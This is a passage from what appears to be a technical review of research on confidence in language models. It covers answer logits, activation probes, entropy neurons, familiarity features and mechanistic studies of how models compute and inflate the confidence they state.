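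The 2016 proof by Hangya and colleagues already required an observer who can't tell how hard each trial is, but an observer can see how blurred an image is. An ideal observer who judges the blur accurately may become more confident on errors as the image gets clearer, so a flat error line could come from an observer who judges the blur only roughly.

But Kumaran and colleagues apply the defense unevenly. They count the folded-X in the city task as support, even though the process model there is also loosely specified, since they call the population ratio "only a noisy proxy" for the model's evidence. Yet they treat Gemma 3's flat error line as neutral, even though it came from the contrast task, where the process model is as well specified as anywhere in the paper. The test can't fail if they count every folded-X as support and never treat its absence as counterevidence.

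If researchers can appeal to a model's own evidence and redefine *d* after seeing the results as whatever the model was responding to, they can call almost any heuristic score a readout of *d*, because any score is a perfect readout of itself. Kumaran and colleagues include irrelevant information in their definition of a heuristic score, but then describe a model that uses irrelevant information as possibly ideal relative to its own evidence. The two hypotheses are distinct only if the experimenter says beforehand what counts as evidence.

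For blurred scenes, researchers could do this by simulating two ideal observers, one that can judge the blur and one that can't, and publishing the error slope each predicts before running the model. They could also state the blur level in the prompt. This should make the model more confident in its errors on clear images if it uses difficulty the way an ideal observer does, but should have no effect if its LD ignores difficulty.

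The third explanation has some independent support from work on text. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) measures a model's probabilities for various answers to an arithmetic problem, then gives it a message proposing one of them and measures again. Among the answers that the message didn't propose, the new probabilities were proportional to the old ones raised to some power. Under Bayes' rule the power would be 1 if a mistaken message is equally likely whichever of those answers is true. The measured power was between 0.20 and 0.65 in nine models. With a power of 0.5, an answer that had been four times as likely as another becomes only twice as likely, though the message proposed neither. The power was also higher when a value came from a user's sentence than when the same value came from a software tool.

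Answer logits may behave more like the ideal observer's evidence as models get larger. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared how much models' credences changed after new evidence with the change that Bayes' theorem requires. Across five model families, the correlation between the two was higher in larger and more capable models. However, correlation can't detect updates that are all too small by the same factor, since a model whose updates were always half the required size would still have a correlation of 1.

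### Posterior or raw evidence

Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge that the four signatures can't show whether LD represents the probability of being correct or only the strength of the evidence. In *Probability versus Evidence*, Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev say that research on people has the same problem because it relies on simple two-choice tasks.

The raw size of LD doesn't directly give the probability of being correct. If |LD| were the log odds of being correct, each additional unit would multiply those odds by *e*, or roughly 2.7. On the contrast task, within strength bins, the factor was about 62 for Qwen, 1.7 for Gemma 3 and 2.0 for Gemma 4. Kumaran and colleagues got good calibration from Qwen only after they used their answer key to fit a temperature for each task. That temperature contains information about how reliable the evidence is.

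As in experiments on people, we can tell the two readings apart only by changing the reliability of the evidence independently of its strength. Suppose a model's answers with an |LD| of 3 are right 88% of the time on clean images. If answers with the same |LD| are just as often right on degraded images, LD accounts for reliability, as a posterior should. If they are right only 62% of the time, LD is closer to raw evidence. This comparison isn't possible with the contrast, size and shape tasks because they vary strength and reliability together.

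Changing how often each answer is correct would provide another test. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) writes the relation as

log odds after the evidence = log-evidence + prior log odds

The paper estimates the log-evidence for a text by comparing the probabilities that a language model gives it under a factual condition and a non-factual one. With log-evidence of 2 and even prior odds, the posterior is 88%. If only one such text in ten is true, the prior log odds are −2.2 and the same evidence gives a posterior of 45%. The contrast task could test whether the LD includes the prior, if an experimenter told the model that the right-hand patch has the higher contrast on 90% of trials. If the LD behaved like a posterior, it would shift toward "right" by 2.2 on every image, after rescaling by the temperature. If it behaved like raw evidence, it would not change.

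### From two answers to open questions

All of these results come from one paper, and no independent replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026. The three open models have 7 or 12 billion parameters. Only the city task used text alone, and every question had two possible answers, each a single word or letter.

With more than two possible answers, one logit difference no longer determines the model's probability for its choice. At a temperature of 1, an answer whose logit is 2 higher than that of its only alternative has a probability of 88%. If there are ten alternatives, each with a logit 2 lower, the answer's probability is 42%. An open question such as who directed *Fight Club* has many possible wrong answers and many ways to word the right one, so it isn't clear which logits to compare.

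Open questions also lack a measure of how strong the evidence is. A population ratio works for pairs of cities because the correct answer depends on the two populations, but no similar number measures how strongly the facts favor David Fincher over Sofia Coppola. Researchers could use how often a name appears near the film's title in the training text, but that would measure the model's exposure to the answer rather than the evidence for it. Kumaran and colleagues think the framework can extend to other discrete answers if someone first specifies how evidence leads to a choice. Until then, researchers can check whether logits predict correctness on open questions, but they can't run the test meant to distinguish an ideal observer's evidence from a heuristic score.

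## Signs of confidence in the model's internal activations

A model's activations might predict its mistakes earlier or better than its answer logits do. Researchers test this by training probes, which are simple classifiers, on the activations.

### How a probe works and what it can show

To train a probe for correctness, a researcher runs the model on questions with known answers. For each question, the researcher saves the activations of one layer at one token and labels them "right" or "wrong" according to the model's answer. One of the simplest probes averages the activations for each label and draws a line from the "wrong" average to the "right" one. The score of a new question is its position along that line, measured from the midpoint:

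score = (*h* − *m*) · *w* ÷ ‖*w*‖

Here *h* is the list of activations for the new question, *m* is the midpoint, *w* is the "right" average minus the "wrong" average, and ‖*w*‖ is the length of *w*. Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then *w* is (2, 0), *m* is (2, 1), and a question with activations (2.5, 4) scores 0.5. The second number doesn't affect the score because its average is the same for right and wrong answers.

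The researcher tests the probe on questions it wasn't trained on, usually by AUROC. A high AUROC shows that the activations contain information that correlates with correctness, but that information may not be confidence. In the earlier example, the model gets 95% of geography questions and 65% of chemistry questions right. A probe that detected only the subject would have an AUROC of 0.73 on an equal mixture of the two.

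Even if a probe detects correctness, the model may not use the same information to choose its answer. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained two probes on the same activations, one to predict the correct option and one to predict the option the model would choose. The probe for the correct option was right more often than the model. The probe for the model's choice was often over 90% accurate, so the activations also contained information about the wrong answers the model was about to give.

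The paper concludes that models encode correct answers that they fail to give. But the probe was trained on an answer key for each benchmark, which the model did not have. If a model picks option A too often, for example, a probe can learn to correct for this bias without uncovering any hidden knowledge. To show that a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the output changes.

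### Predicting success from the question alone

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested P(IK), which measures query-level confidence from the question alone, on Anthropic's own models and released no code. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, ran a similar test on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They saved the activations at the last token of each question, before the model began its answer, and trained difference-of-averages probes on TriviaQA. The probes did poorly in early layers and stopped improving around the middle of the network.

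They compared the probes with the confidence the model stated when asked, and with a classifier that received a numerical summary of the question's text from a separate OpenAI model. This classifier had no access to the tested model's activations. The probes and the text classifiers were trained only on TriviaQA. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
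|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Math word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On TriviaQA, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models. Since the classifier has no access to the model's internal state, a good deal of what predicts success on trivia must be in the wording of the question. The probe did better on new kinds of question. It beat both alternatives for every model on cities and birth years, which suggests that it had learned something less tied to trivia. But the text classifier was better for Qwen 2.5 7B on Olympic medals, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama's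 stated confidence was better than the probe on arithmetic (0.91 against 0.84).

No method worked on the word problems. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models may represent factual and arithmetic correctness separately, but the probe succeeded on simple arithmetic, which indicates that the difficulty comes from multi-step reasoning rather than from numbers. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of question did reasonably well on every dataset, so the activations do contain some information about success on word problems. These probes learned directions that were mostly at right angles to one another, except for cities and birth years. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as a sign that some probes had learned dataset-specific cues that happened to correlate with correctness.

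Some models answered "I don't know" to some questions even though the prompt urged them to answer, and those questions had the lowest probe scores. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues therefore suggest calling the direction a confidence direction. But they counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when training the probe, so it may have learned in part to recognize questions that the model would decline.

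### Familiar and unfamiliar names

For Mistral 7B on birth years, the question-only probe's scores look at least as much like a measure of fame as of confidence in a date. Among the model's correct answers, those for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores, and the one for the British actor Jim Carter had one of the lowest. A. A. Milne, who wrote *Winnie-the-Pooh*, also had a very high score, but the model gave his birth year as 1892 instead of 1882.

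Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found signals for familiar names directly in a model's activations. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions, called features, correspond to something a person can recognize. Ferrando and colleagues asked two sizes of Gemma 2, a Google model, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labeled a name "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and left out the rest.

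The researchers compared how often each feature was active on known and unknown names, then chose the features that best separated the two across all four categories. These were in the middle layers. One feature was active on familiar names such as LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and another was active on unknown names such as "Wilson Brown", "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The unknown-name feature doesn't just respond to rare words, because "20", "Angry" and "Men" are all common.

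The researchers then changed the features to see whether the model's behavior depended on them. Without any change, the smaller Gemma 2 chat model declined some of 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction to its activations raised the refusal rate to almost 100%, and could make it refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals slightly, and in one case made the model invent facts about a nonexistent person named Wilson Brown.

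The added directions were about twice as large as the activations, and an addition that large could disturb the model in other ways. A gentler experiment by Ferrando and colleagues is therefore more convincing. They altered the model's weights so that no layer could add anything along the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

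They also traced part of the mechanism. When a model recalls a fact, components called attention heads copy information about the name to the position where the answer will appear. The unknown-name direction reduces the attention these heads pay to the name, so they copy less of this information. The dictionary of features came from the base model, yet the features controlled refusals in the chat model, so post-training apparently used a signal that pre-training had already produced.

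Familiarity, like the name-frequency score imagined earlier, can mislead on obscure details about famous people. Ferrando and colleagues say that this kind of self-knowledge may apply only to recalling facts. They also report other features that appear to represent uncertainty and that predict wrong answers.

### Probes at the answer itself

Once the model has written an answer, a probe can use the activations for that answer. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, noticed that earlier work had usually probed the last token of the response, which may come long after the answer. They use the term "exact answer tokens" for the tokens that, if changed, would change whether the response is correct. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city…", these are the tokens of "Hartford".

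They tested four small open models on ten datasets. The signal was strong at the end of the question, weakened as the response began, and peaked at the exact answer tokens. The table gives AUROCs for two of the models on trivia, math, and Winobias, which tests whether gender stereotypes affect how a model interprets pronouns.

| Signal | Mistral-7B: trivia | Winobias | Math | Llama 3 8B: trivia | Winobias | Math |
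|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit among the answer tokens | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| P(True), using only the exact answer | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last token of response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe, exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

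The probe at the answer scored highest in every comparison, though it beat the logits by only 0.04 for Llama on trivia. It had the advantage over the logits of being trained on thousands of right and wrong answers to the same kind of question. On Winobias, a probe at the end of the question scored at least 0.80 before the model had given an answer. Most of the answer probe's lead over the logits on Winobias could therefore come from detecting sentences that the model tends to get wrong.

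Transfer between datasets is a harder test. Orgad and colleagues found that a probe trained on one dataset rarely outperformed the best logit method, which needs no training, on another, even though they counted a probe that ranked answers in reverse order as a success. The probes usually scored above 0.5 on the new dataset, and earlier researchers had taken such scores as evidence that models have a general representation of truth. Transfer worked better between datasets that call for similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. The failure on GSM8K a year later, with question-only probes on other models, fits this pattern.

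Orgad and colleagues also tested which kinds of mistake can be detected from the activations. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and grouped the questions by how the answers varied. Probes identified questions that drew more than ten different answers with AUROCs from 0.84 to 0.90. They did much worse, at 0.59 to 0.67, on questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. The activations are therefore far better for detecting varied guesses than repeated mistakes, which agreement across samples also misses.

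Still, the probes found information that the model's choices didn't reflect. When Orgad and colleagues used a probe to pick the best of the 30 sampled answers, accuracy improved on all three tasks. For Mistral-7B on trivia, it rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some categories of question, including those where the model mostly gave one particular wrong answer but gave the right one at least once. The researchers used the answer key to define these categories. If a right answer is available and the model rarely chooses it, almost any useful signal will improve on the model's choice. There was little to gain on questions the model mostly got right.

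### Neurons that adjust sharpness

Some neurons near the output, called entropy neurons, change how confident the model is in its next token while hardly changing which token it prefers. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how they work. A neuron here is a single unit in a layer that adds a fixed pattern, scaled up or down, to the activations.

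Two steps turn the final activations into logits. First, layer normalization subtracts the average from each activation and divides the result by the standard deviation, so that the activations' overall size is always about the same. Then the unembedding matrix, a large table of weights, converts them into one logit per token. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, it converts 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. Stolfo and colleagues found that about a dozen of the 768 directions have almost no effect on any logit.

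Entropy neurons write almost entirely along directions that have little direct effect on the logits. This makes the activations larger, so layer normalization divides everything by a larger number. Suppose the part of the activations that affects the logits has length 3, and an entropy neuron adds a part of length 4 at right angles to it. The total length is now 5 (3² + 4² = 5²), so normalization shrinks the useful part to 60% of its former size. Every difference between logits shrinks by the same proportion, but the order of the tokens stays the same. If there are two possible tokens and their logits differ by 2, the difference falls to 1.2 and the likelier token's probability falls from 88% to 77%.

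To confirm this route, Stolfo and colleagues fixed individual neurons at their average activity and measured how much the model's predictions changed, first normally and then with the divisor in layer normalization held constant. Holding the divisor constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. They found entropy neurons in several families of models with up to 7 billion parameters.

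An entropy neuron shrinks the logits as temperature scaling does, but by an amount that varies with the text. It can therefore lower the probability of one answer more than that of another, which can change their ranking by confidence and could improve AUROC as well as calibration.

One neuron in GPT-2 Small slightly worsened the model's correct predictions but reduced the penalty when the model was confidently wrong. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100-token passages, each followed by an exact copy. During the copy, the model could predict each token with high confidence, and the neuron became more active. When they limited the neuron's activity to its average level from the first reading, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. When they switched off the attention heads that detect repetition, the neuron's activity fell almost to its level on the first reading.

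The same paper describes token frequency neurons, which move the model's predictions toward or away from how often each token occurs in general. Moving toward these frequencies is a reasonable fallback when the model has little information about the next token. Unlike entropy neurons, token frequency neurons change the logits directly, and by different amounts for different tokens.

These experiments give stronger evidence than a probe can that the model uses the signal, because they change the signal and measure the result. But they only examine next-token prediction in ordinary text. They don't show that entropy neurons become more active when a model is unsure of a fact, such as who directed a film.

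### The state just before the answer

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* examines how a model's answer probability and stated confidence relate to its activations. Gemma 3 27B answered four-option SimpleQA questions. The researchers recorded its calibrated answer probability and, in a separate run, its stated confidence. They then trained probes to predict each number from the activations at the colon after "Answer", the last token before the model chose an option.

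The paper reports its results as R², the share of the variation in a quantity that a prediction accounts for. At layer 37 of about 60, predictions from the activations accounted for 58% of the variation in answer probability and 39% of the variation in stated confidence. The correlation between these two signals was only 0.37. Adding the activations to answer probability improved the prediction of stated confidence by 27 percentage points, while adding answer probability to the activations improved it by only 0.2. Similarly, when predicting answer probability, adding the activations to stated confidence gave a gain of 45 points, while adding stated confidence to the activations gave 0.2. The paper concludes that each signal reflects only part of a richer internal state.

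The result for answer probability is partly expected, because the model computes its answer logits from the activations at that colon. The information therefore has to be there by the last layer, where R² reached 74%. The result for stated confidence is more informative. Stated confidence came from a later run, yet activations from before the answer predicted it, best at layers 37 to 40 and less well in later layers. This suggests that the model derives stated confidence from something other than its final logits.

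Richer information is also not necessarily more accurate. A probe trained to predict correctness from the same activations had an AUROC of only 0.59, compared with 0.63 for answer probability and 0.53 for stated confidence. This probe did not reveal any hidden knowledge of which answers were right.

### Confidence, difficulty or topic

What a probe finds depends first on the labels used to train it. If the labels record the confidence a model states, the probe will find whatever drives those statements, whether or not they are accurate. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) traces inflated stated confidence to components in the middle and later layers, but warns that its measure tracks what the model states and not its uncertainty about the facts. If the labels record whether answers are right or wrong, the probe may instead pick up the difficulty or topic of the question,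 since both also predict correctness.

Comparing a probe with a classifier that sees only the text is a useful but incomplete control. The OpenAI summary of a question may leave out details that make the question hard, and a probe could beat the classifier by detecting those details. A better control would be a probe on another model's activations. If a probe on Mistral's activations predicted Llama's mistakes as well as a probe on Llama's own activations, both would be detecting difficulty that the two models share. If the Llama probe did better, that would suggest it was detecting something specific to Llama.

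Another control is to probe the activations at different positions. In the experiment on Gemma 3, probes at the last token of the question, before the options, accounted for none of the variation in either confidence signal, so the signal at the colon must come from how the model processed the options and not from the topic alone. Differences between the tasks may explain why question-only probes succeeded on trivia but not here. SimpleQA questions are all deliberately hard, so familiarity may vary less between them, and a model that predicts a list of options will follow has less need to compute an answer before processing them.

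Researchers can also test whether activations still predict a model's behavior after controlling for difficulty and topic. The Gemma 3 activations helped predict whether the model would later decline to answer, with an AUROC of 0.77 after the researchers accounted for both confidence signals. Controlling for difficulty, topic and how easily a search could find relevant text lowered this only to 0.75. But the controls were rough. Difficulty was GPT-4o's accuracy on the question over 20 runs, and the measure of topic kept only 23% of the variation in the text summaries. The paper doesn't establish what the remaining signal was, but it was not knowledge of the right answer, because the part of the correctness probe's score that the two confidence signals didn't explain predicted declining no better than chance.

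The cleanest control is to keep the question fixed and change the answer, as in Xia and colleagues' sensitivity test, so that neither topic nor difficulty can favor one candidate. Orgad and colleagues did this when they used probes to select among 30 sampled answers to the same question, and the probes chose better than a majority vote in several categories. This is the best evidence here that activations encode confidence in a particular response, though it comes from small models and from probes trained on the same task.

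## How a model computes the confidence it states

Most people who use a language model can't see its logits or activations, so they have only the confidence it states. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy et al., 2026) investigates when a model computes this number and what the number measures. The model could evaluate its answer only when prompted for a rating, or it could do so while processing the answer, store the result in its activations and retrieve it later. The result could be a readout of the probabilities the model gave the answer's tokens (a first-order account of confidence), or it could come from a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question (a second-order account).

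### The token after the answer

The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. In a first run, Gemma answered questions from TriviaQA. In a second run, the prompt contained the question and Gemma's earlier answer, and Gemma rated its confidence in that answer, without any reasoning, on the ten-class scale described earlier, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Gemma's answers were right 77.4% of the time, and its ratings had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

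The two most important tokens in this prompt are the newline immediately after the answer and the colon at the end. Gemma computes the logits for the first word of its rating from the activations at that colon.

A token's activations can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. The rating instructions come after the newline, so they can't affect the activations there. If changing those activations changes the rating, Gemma must have computed something relevant to the rating before the instructions appeared.

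The prompt first introduces a question and the model's earlier answer, which may suggest that an evaluation will follow. In the run that produced the answers, the confidence instructions came first. The design can therefore show that Gemma evaluates an answer before it is explicitly asked to, but not that it evaluates every answer in an ordinary conversation.

### Steering the activations

Activation steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations to see how its output changes. Kumaran and colleagues computed a direction by averaging Gemma's activations over 25 trials that it rated "Almost certain" and subtracting its average activations over 25 trials that it rated "No chance". Gemma had answered correctly in all 50 trials, so the direction captures the difference in ratings, not in correctness. They then added or subtracted this direction at one token and one layer at a time while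 Gemma rated 200 other answers.

Steering at the newline moved the ratings up or down as intended, most strongly at layers 21–25. Steering at the final colon worked best at layers 30–35. We'd expect this order if Gemma stores an evaluation at the newline and later moves it to the colon.

Steering had no effect at the token just after the newline, at an earlier colon in the instructions, or at the first token of the answer. It worked at the answer's last token, but the researchers set that result aside because steering part of the answer might change what Gemma evaluates.

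A large change to the activations could disrupt a model in ways unrelated to confidence. The paper reports that its changes stayed within the natural variation between trials, but its table supports this only for the weaker of the two main steering strengths. Activations at the newline normally have a cosine similarity of 0.998 to 1 between trials, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Stronger steering lowered the similarity to the original activations to 0.992–0.994. General disruption is an unlikely explanation, though, because the same steering at the neighboring token changed the activations there about as much without affecting the rating.

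### Removing and restoring information

Activation patching tests whether one location holds enough information to restore a behavior that the researcher has disrupted. For 200 answers with high ratings, the researchers replaced each answer token's input to the network with an average over 100 other trials. This removed the answer's content, and Gemma's ratings fell to the lowest class. The researchers then put back the original activations at one token in one layer and left everything else corrupted.

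Restoring the newline at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence. For example, if the corruption had lowered a rating from 85% to 5%, restoring the newline would raise it to about 24%. Restoring the next token recovered nothing (−1.4%). Restoring the final colon in late layers recovered nearly all the lost confidence, but that is almost guaranteed, since Gemma computes the rating directly from those activations.

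Kumaran and colleagues argue that we shouldn't expect one location to restore everything, because the corrupted answer still affects all the other tokens and layers. This is reasonable, but the same figure would also fit a model in which much of the information takes other routes.

A related method, called noising or mean ablation, tests whether the model's confidence rating depends on the activations at a given token. The researchers replaced those activations with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials, which erases whatever is specific to the current answer. Replacing them at the newline partly disrupted the ratings, most strongly at layer 25, and replacing them at the final colon did so from about layer 30. Replacing them at the token after the newline had no effect.

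### Swapping activations between trials

The newline's activations might only encode the content of the answer, which later layers then evaluate. To test this, the researchers copied these activations from one trial (the donor) into another (the recipient), without changing the recipient's question or answer.

A low-confidence donor lowered the rating of a high-confidence recipient, and a high-confidence donor raised the rating of a low-confidence one. The effect peaked at layer 26. Because any swap brings in foreign content, the researchers also ran control swaps that gave the same recipients donors of similar confidence. Swaps between different confidence levels shifted the rating further toward the donor's level than the controls did. Swaps at the token after the newline produced no such shift.

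The experiment shows that the newline's activations carry information that sets the confidence rating, even when moved to an unrelated question, but it doesn't show what that information is based on. The researchers matched donors to recipients by question and answer length but not by topic, so a low-confidence donor may have come from an obscure topic, and its activations may have carried a general signal that the topic was obscure. A stricter test would use two answers to the same question, for instance by moving the newline's activations from the answer "Tarantino" to the answer "Fincher" after a question about who directed *Fight Club*.

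### Blocking the routes between tokens

Through attention, a token's activations take in information from earlier tokens. Researchers can block this flow between two tokens by setting the attention from one to the other to zero. If Gemma computed its confidence only at the final colon, blocking that colon's attention to the question and answer should change many ratings. Doing so changed the first token of the rating in about 10% of trials, no more than blocking the colon's attention to the token after the newline did.

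But blocking the colon from the newline also had no effect. The researchers suspected that the information was traveling through the instructions, which put more than a hundred tokens between the newline and the colon, so they wrote a much shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. With this prompt, blocking the colon from the newline changed up to 21% of the digits, mostly at layers 30–36, while blocking the colon from the question and answer still changed about 10%. Blocking the newline from the answer changed about 20%, at layers 22–28. Information therefore seems to pass from the answer to the newline and then to the colon.

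These results rule out one version of computation on request, in which the final colon attends directly to the question and answer. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the results rule out computation on request altogether, but tokens within the instructions could attend to the answer after the request has begun and pass an evaluation on to the colon.

With the full prompt, 70% of the ratings changed when the researchers stopped every token after the answer from reading it, and 40% still changed when they let only the newline read it. This suggests that the newline carries a good part of the information and that other later tokens also contribute. The paper calls stored retrieval the dominant route, but none of its experiments compares the newline's share with that of the other routes combined.

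### What the stored signal adds to token probabilities

The researchers tested whether the stored signal is only a summary of token probabilities by trying to predict Gemma's ratings from six measures of the answer tokens' log-probabilities: the average, minimum, maximum, and variance, plus the values for the first and last tokens. These measures accounted for 10% of the variation in the ratings. Adding the newline's activations at layer 40 raised that share by 38 percentage points.

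Similarly, steering, patching and noising the activations at the colon just before the answer had no effect on the rating. Gemma computes the probabilities for the first answer token from those activations, so a rating based on those probabilities might have depended on them. In a separate analysis with different probe settings, activations at that colon accounted for about 20% of the variation in ratings, and those at the newline for about 75%.

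This is good evidence that the rating isn't a direct readout of the answer's token probabilities, but weaker evidence that Gemma evaluates the answer in a richer way. Some of the extra variation could be habit or noise. Gemma's ratings of the same answers in the two runs had a correlation of 0.63, so the earlier ratings accounted for only 40% of the variation in the later ones. The extra 38 points also come from layer 40, well after the layers where changing the newline had its largest effect, so some of that information may not affect the rating.

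The token probabilities also measured the evidence behind the choice imperfectly, because they cover only one wording of the answer. A rating based on the combined probability of all wordings would differ from the probability of any one wording, but it would still use the same evidence as the answer.

Token probabilities also depend on the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured the probabilities of the same answers after different prompts. The typical probability of an answer token, averaged over five small open models and four question sets, was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The prompt a researcher uses to measure these probabilities could therefore change how much of a model's stated confidence they explain.

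The separate evaluation did not make Gemma's stated confidence a better predictor of correctness than its token probabilities. The stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability.

The stored signal may be more useful for finding errors. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had models check their answers and then try to correct them. Stated confidence was a far better predictor than token probabilities of whether a model would detect an error, and the activations at the newline were better still. The activations also predicted which errors a model could correct, which none of the behavioral signals did. A habit of giving high ratings wouldn't explain that result, though the signal might partly reflect how easy the question is.

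### Other prompts and models

The newline also affected Gemma's confidence ratings when the scale ran from 0 to 100, and when the questions were math problems or multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. It affected the ratings of Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model with 28 layers, too, although steering had a weaker effect in Qwen. In both models, the effects at the newline came in earlier layers than those at the final colon.

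The main experiments suppressed written reasoning. To check whether the results hold with reasoning, the researchers tested Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that wrote out its reasoning, answered, and then rated its confidence without further reasoning. They corrupted the question, the reasoning trace and the answer. Restoring the newline after the response recovered much of the confidence, but restoring the next token had no effect. Swaps at the newline also moved the ratings, mainly upward. Magistral rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain", which left few low-confidence trials.

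Noising the newline in Magistral had no effect. Magistral's activations carried more and more information about the eventual rating as the trace went on, and the last token of the trace carried about as much as the newline. Noising the newline may therefore have left other copies of this information intact. In a reasoning model, the evaluation seems to build up along the trace.

The researchers kept the wording the same within each rating format, so they didn't test whether, for example, an instruction to sound uncertain would change the stored signal or only how the model turns it into a rating.

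### Components that inflate the rating

A model can store a useful evaluation and still state a number that is far too high. Zhao and colleagues looked for the parts of the network that raise this number in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a question and then stated a confidence from 0 to 99.

They measured the pressure toward a high number as a difference in logits:

score = average logit of high numbers (70 to 99) − average logit of low numbers (0 to 30)

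For each wrong answer, the researchers made a second version of the prompt with the correct answer in its place. They kept the cases in which this substitution sharply lowered the score, meaning that the model had favored high confidence for its own wrong answer but much less for the correct one. They then estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the drop. To do this, they multiplied the change in the signal that the connection carries by the sensitivity of the score to that signal, averaged over five steps between the two versions.

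In each network, the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, reproduced at least about 70% of the effect on their own, and removing them cut the score by 74–79%. Qwen's main components were feed-forward blocks in layers 24–35 of 36. These blocks transform the activations at each token separately. Llama's main components included one attention head in layer 14 and several feed-forward blocks in later layers. Many of the same components ranked highest on all three question sets.

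The researchers tried other substitutes for Qwen's wrong answers to see what these components respond to. In one example, Qwen had answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation.

| Substitute | Example | Average change in score | Original top ten components found again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 | 10 |
| Correct answer, other wording | political leader | −8.24 | 9 |
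| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 | 7 |

The score fell by a similar amount whether the substitute was right or wrong. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these components raise confidence in the model's answer largely regardless of whether it is true.

That conclusion applies to the cases they selected. They left out wrong answers for which the correct substitute raised the score. When they ran the same search on those answers, none of the top ten components matched the original ten. The network may therefore have other components that respond when it recognizes a correct answer.

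### What editing the components does

The researchers then edited the ten most important components while the model stated its confidence. In mean ablation, they replaced each component's output at the last token with its average from the prompts containing correct answers. In steering, they subtracted a fraction of the average difference between the two kinds of prompt. The table compares the resulting ECE with that of Platt scaling, which doesn't change the network but fits an S-shaped curve that maps stated confidence to accuracy.

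| Model and questions | No change | Mean ablation | Best steering | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, PopQA (facts) | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Llama, NQOpen (search questions) | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Qwen, NQOpen | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Steering greatly reduced the calibration error in every row, and in the larger Qwen2.5-7B too. Platt scaling did better each time, even though the comparison favored steering. The researchers chose the best steering strength on the same data they report, but they fitted Platt scaling on one half of the data and tested it on the other. They don't claim to beat standard calibration. The result is mainly useful as evidence that these components help cause the inflated numbers.

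When the researchers increased the steering strength for Llama on PopQA from 0.5 to 0.6, ECE fell from 0.063 to 0.020, but the Brier score worsened from 0.146 to 0.161. The answers were the same both times, so the stronger steering probably brought average confidence closer to accuracy while making the ratings less informative about individual answers.

The edits left accuracy unchanged because the researchers applied them only after the model had given its answer. The paper doesn't report what would happen to the answers if the edits were active throughout.

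### Stored evaluation and late inflation

The two studies' findings are compatible. In Gemma, information about confidence reaches the final colon around the middle of the network. In Qwen2.5-3B, the components that inflate the stated number act at the last token, mostly in the final third of the network. A model could store an evaluation after the answer, retrieve it at the last token, and then inflate the confidence before stating it as a number.

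This is a conjecture, because the studies used different models and rating scales, and Zhao and colleagues didn't intervene at the token after the answer. Someone could test it by swapping the newline's activations in a model whose inflating components have been steered. If those components only raise the rating by a constant amount, the swap should move the rating by about as much as it does without steering.

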